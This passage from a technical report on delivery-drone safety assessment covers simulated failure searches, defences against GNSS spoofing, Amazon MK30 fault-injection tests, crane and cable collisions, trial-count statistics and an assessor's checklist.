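The sum covers only the runs that failed, N is the total number of runs, p(x) is the probability of scenario x in service, and q(x) is the probability that the search chose it. If the search chose a scenario 1,000 times as often as it occurs in service, a failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. But for spoofing, p(x) is mostly guesswork because attackers choose when and where to transmit.

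A search can also exploit mistakes in the simulator, such as a branch that appears in the camera image but is missing from the collision model, so engineers should repeat the important failures on the bench or in flight.

A search that finds no failures is only limited evidence of safety, because some failures have no near misses to guide the search. For example, the MK30s that switched off their motors in 2024 could have kept a normal clearance until they fell.

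### Standard attacks and image scores

Abbas and colleagues recommend that the FAA judge operators' safety cases partly by how well their drones withstand a catalogue of moderate and covert spoofing attacks. The project's simulator defines these attacks, and the guidance covers threats to GNSS, gyroscopes and accelerometers. A shared catalogue would make results from different manufacturers comparable. But manufacturers could tune their detectors to the attacks they know, so an assessor should add some they have not seen.

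The project recommends watermarking as a baseline defence. Watermarking software generally adds small random changes to the drone's control commands and checks whether the sensors register the resulting movements. A false GNSS track that does not show those movements would stand out. To avoid detection, a spoofer would have to observe the movements and copy them into the false signals almost immediately.

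The same project tested how well software detects other drones at various distances and in degraded images. It proposes using an image-quality score to decide how much extra safety margin a drone needs, and setting a threshold at which the drone should change its route or end the mission.

An engineer could use such a score to set a speed limit. If tests at a certain score show that the cameras detect branches reliably only up to 8 m away, the earlier stopping formula (with 0.15 s of latency and 6 m/s² of braking) gives a maximum speed of 8.9 m/s. The engineer would have to measure how detection range varies with the score for the drone's own depth network, because a score that predicts whether software can detect another drone may not predict whether it can detect a wire.

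An earlier ASSURE project examined lost, jammed and false GPS and ADS-B signals. *Mitigating GPS and ADS-B Risks for UAS* (Semke, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2023) considers several substitutes for GPS, including signals from mobile-phone masts, camera measurements of movement, and maps of the Earth's magnetic field. The researchers flew a receiver for phone signals and studied a case with only three GPS satellites, one fewer than a receiver needs to calculate its position from GPS alone. Much of the other test data came from simulated flights. Semke and colleagues concluded that industry standards bodies need to provide better safeguards against these failures.

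### Amazon's faults in flight

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to test the response. Amazon describes using software to stop a motor, its speed controller or a propeller on an MK30 drone in flight. The drone must then stay airborne, return to the launch site and land on a pad reserved for such cases. In another test, engineers disable the primary flight computer to check that a backup takes over. They repeat both tests in vertical and horizontal flight, just after launch and at the moment of delivery. Varying the timing is good practice because a drone has less time to recover near the ground.

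Amazon also tested obstacle avoidance with real objects. Staff used a rope to pull a toy across the delivery spot, and pilots flew an aeroplane and a helicopter at the drone from different angles. By early 2025 the company had completed 5,166 flights, totalling 908 hours.

These tests are useful evidence of how the drone handles broken parts and the obstacles Amazon chose. The account mentions no test with false satellite signals or low sun. It also gives no failure counts for the individual tests, so an outsider cannot calculate how reliably the drone recovers.

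### Collisions with a crane and a cable

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Ground crews had scanned the area for new obstacles at about 06:58, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The crane went up between 07:30 and 08:00, and the next scan was not due until about midday. The first drone struck the boom at 09:49.

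The second drone left the delivery centre at 09:56, seven minutes after the first collision, and hit the crane at 09:58. Its flight track appears in the NTSB narratives reproduced in *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025). Both drones recorded a height of about 200 feet (61 m) shortly before impact, but the crane operator estimated that they hit at 150 to 165 feet (46 to 50 m). The narratives do not explain the difference, which may be an error in the operator's estimate.

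AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that Amazon's internal review found no problem with the drones or their supporting technology, and that the company changed its procedures to look for moving obstacles. The drones may well have worked as designed. Amazon plans routes around known obstacles using a model of the area, so if a crane is missing from the model, only the onboard sensors can prevent a collision. A rule that stops launches on a route as soon as a drone disappears could have prevented the second strike.

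The NTSB's findings mention neither spoofing nor glare. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the agency's records, lists calm wind and visibility of 10 miles (16 km). It classifies the document on the first strike as a factual report and gives no probable cause. Both drones were flying east in the morning, with the sun about 40° above the horizon and well to the right of their course. They were not flying into low sun, but sunlight could still have reached a wide-angle camera.

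The MK30 that crashed in Michigan on 20 November 2026 had just delivered a package and was climbing away. The customer noticed a wire above the drone and watched the drone rise into it, according to *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026). He said the impact knocked off a propeller.

If so, the crash shows a limit of fault injection. Amazon tests whether the MK30 can fly home after software stops a propeller, but a cable can also damage other parts, or catch on the aircraft and pull it off balance. Investigators have not yet established why this drone could not recover.

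Nothing published so far links the Michigan crash to spoofing or glare. According to Gil, the NTSB had not decided by 25 November whether to open an investigation alongside the FAA's, although Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* lists both agencies as investigating. A year earlier, another MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas. The NTSB declined to investigate that case, FLYING reported, so an assessor who reads only NTSB reports would miss it.

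### How many trials are enough

If a drone fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials and no failures, the limit is about 1%. If one trial fails, the team needs 473 trials in total to support the same limit, or 628 if two fail.

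The limit applies only to the conditions tested, so 300 flights under cloud give no limit for flights into the sun. If a team divides 300 successful trials equally among cloud, low sun and darkness, each condition has only 100 trials and a limit of about 3%. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 approaches to the same tree on the same afternoon are close to one trial repeated 300 times. A software update can invalidate the old results, so the team has to justify keeping them or start counting again.

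By the same arithmetic, a million simulated flights without a crash support an upper limit of 3 crashes per million flights in the simulator, but the real drone may fail for reasons the simulator does not include.

A 1% failure rate may be acceptable if the dangerous combination is rare. If one flight in 1,000 meets both glare and a false position, and the drone fails in fewer than 1% of those cases, the combination causes fewer than one failure per 100,000 flights. Amazon says its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day, so a fleet of that size could still have one such failure about every 17 days. Testers also need evidence for the one-in-1,000 figure, which can rise quickly if someone starts transmitting false signals near a delivery route.

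If a type of failure never occurred in Amazon's 5,166 test flights, those flights would support an upper limit of about one such failure per 1,700 flights. At 6,000 flights a day, a failure rate at that limit would still mean three or four failures daily. Flight hours alone therefore cannot prove that a large fleet is safe, and the operator also needs analysis and tests that concentrate on the dangerous conditions.

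### The assessor's checklist

An assessor should ask the manufacturer or operator for:

- the exact hardware, software version and failsafe settings used in each test, with every change since;
- a list of what each alarm needs in order to work, including its reference sensor, computer and power supply, and what the drone does when one of these fails;
- tests with slow GNSS drifts at several speeds, showing the slowest drift detected and the largest position error before the alarm;
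- flights towards low sun past thin branches and wires, with an independent measurement of the true distances and a separate count of missed obstacles;
- false alarms per flight hour in the conditions expected in service;
- the longest latency measured with the fallback and all monitors running on a hot computer;
- lost-link tests in which GNSS looks healthy but gives a false position, as well as tests in which GNSS is missing;
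- combined-fault tests with different orders and start times, including the worst cases from an automated search and the results of repeating them on real hardware;
- a comparison of simulated and real flights in the same scenarios;
- the number of trials and failures in each condition, including aborted trials and the reasons for stopping them;
- the procedure for finding new obstacles such as cranes, the longest time between checks, and the rule for stopping launches after a drone is lost;
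- records of incidents and near misses in service, with the tests that the operator added or repeated as a result.
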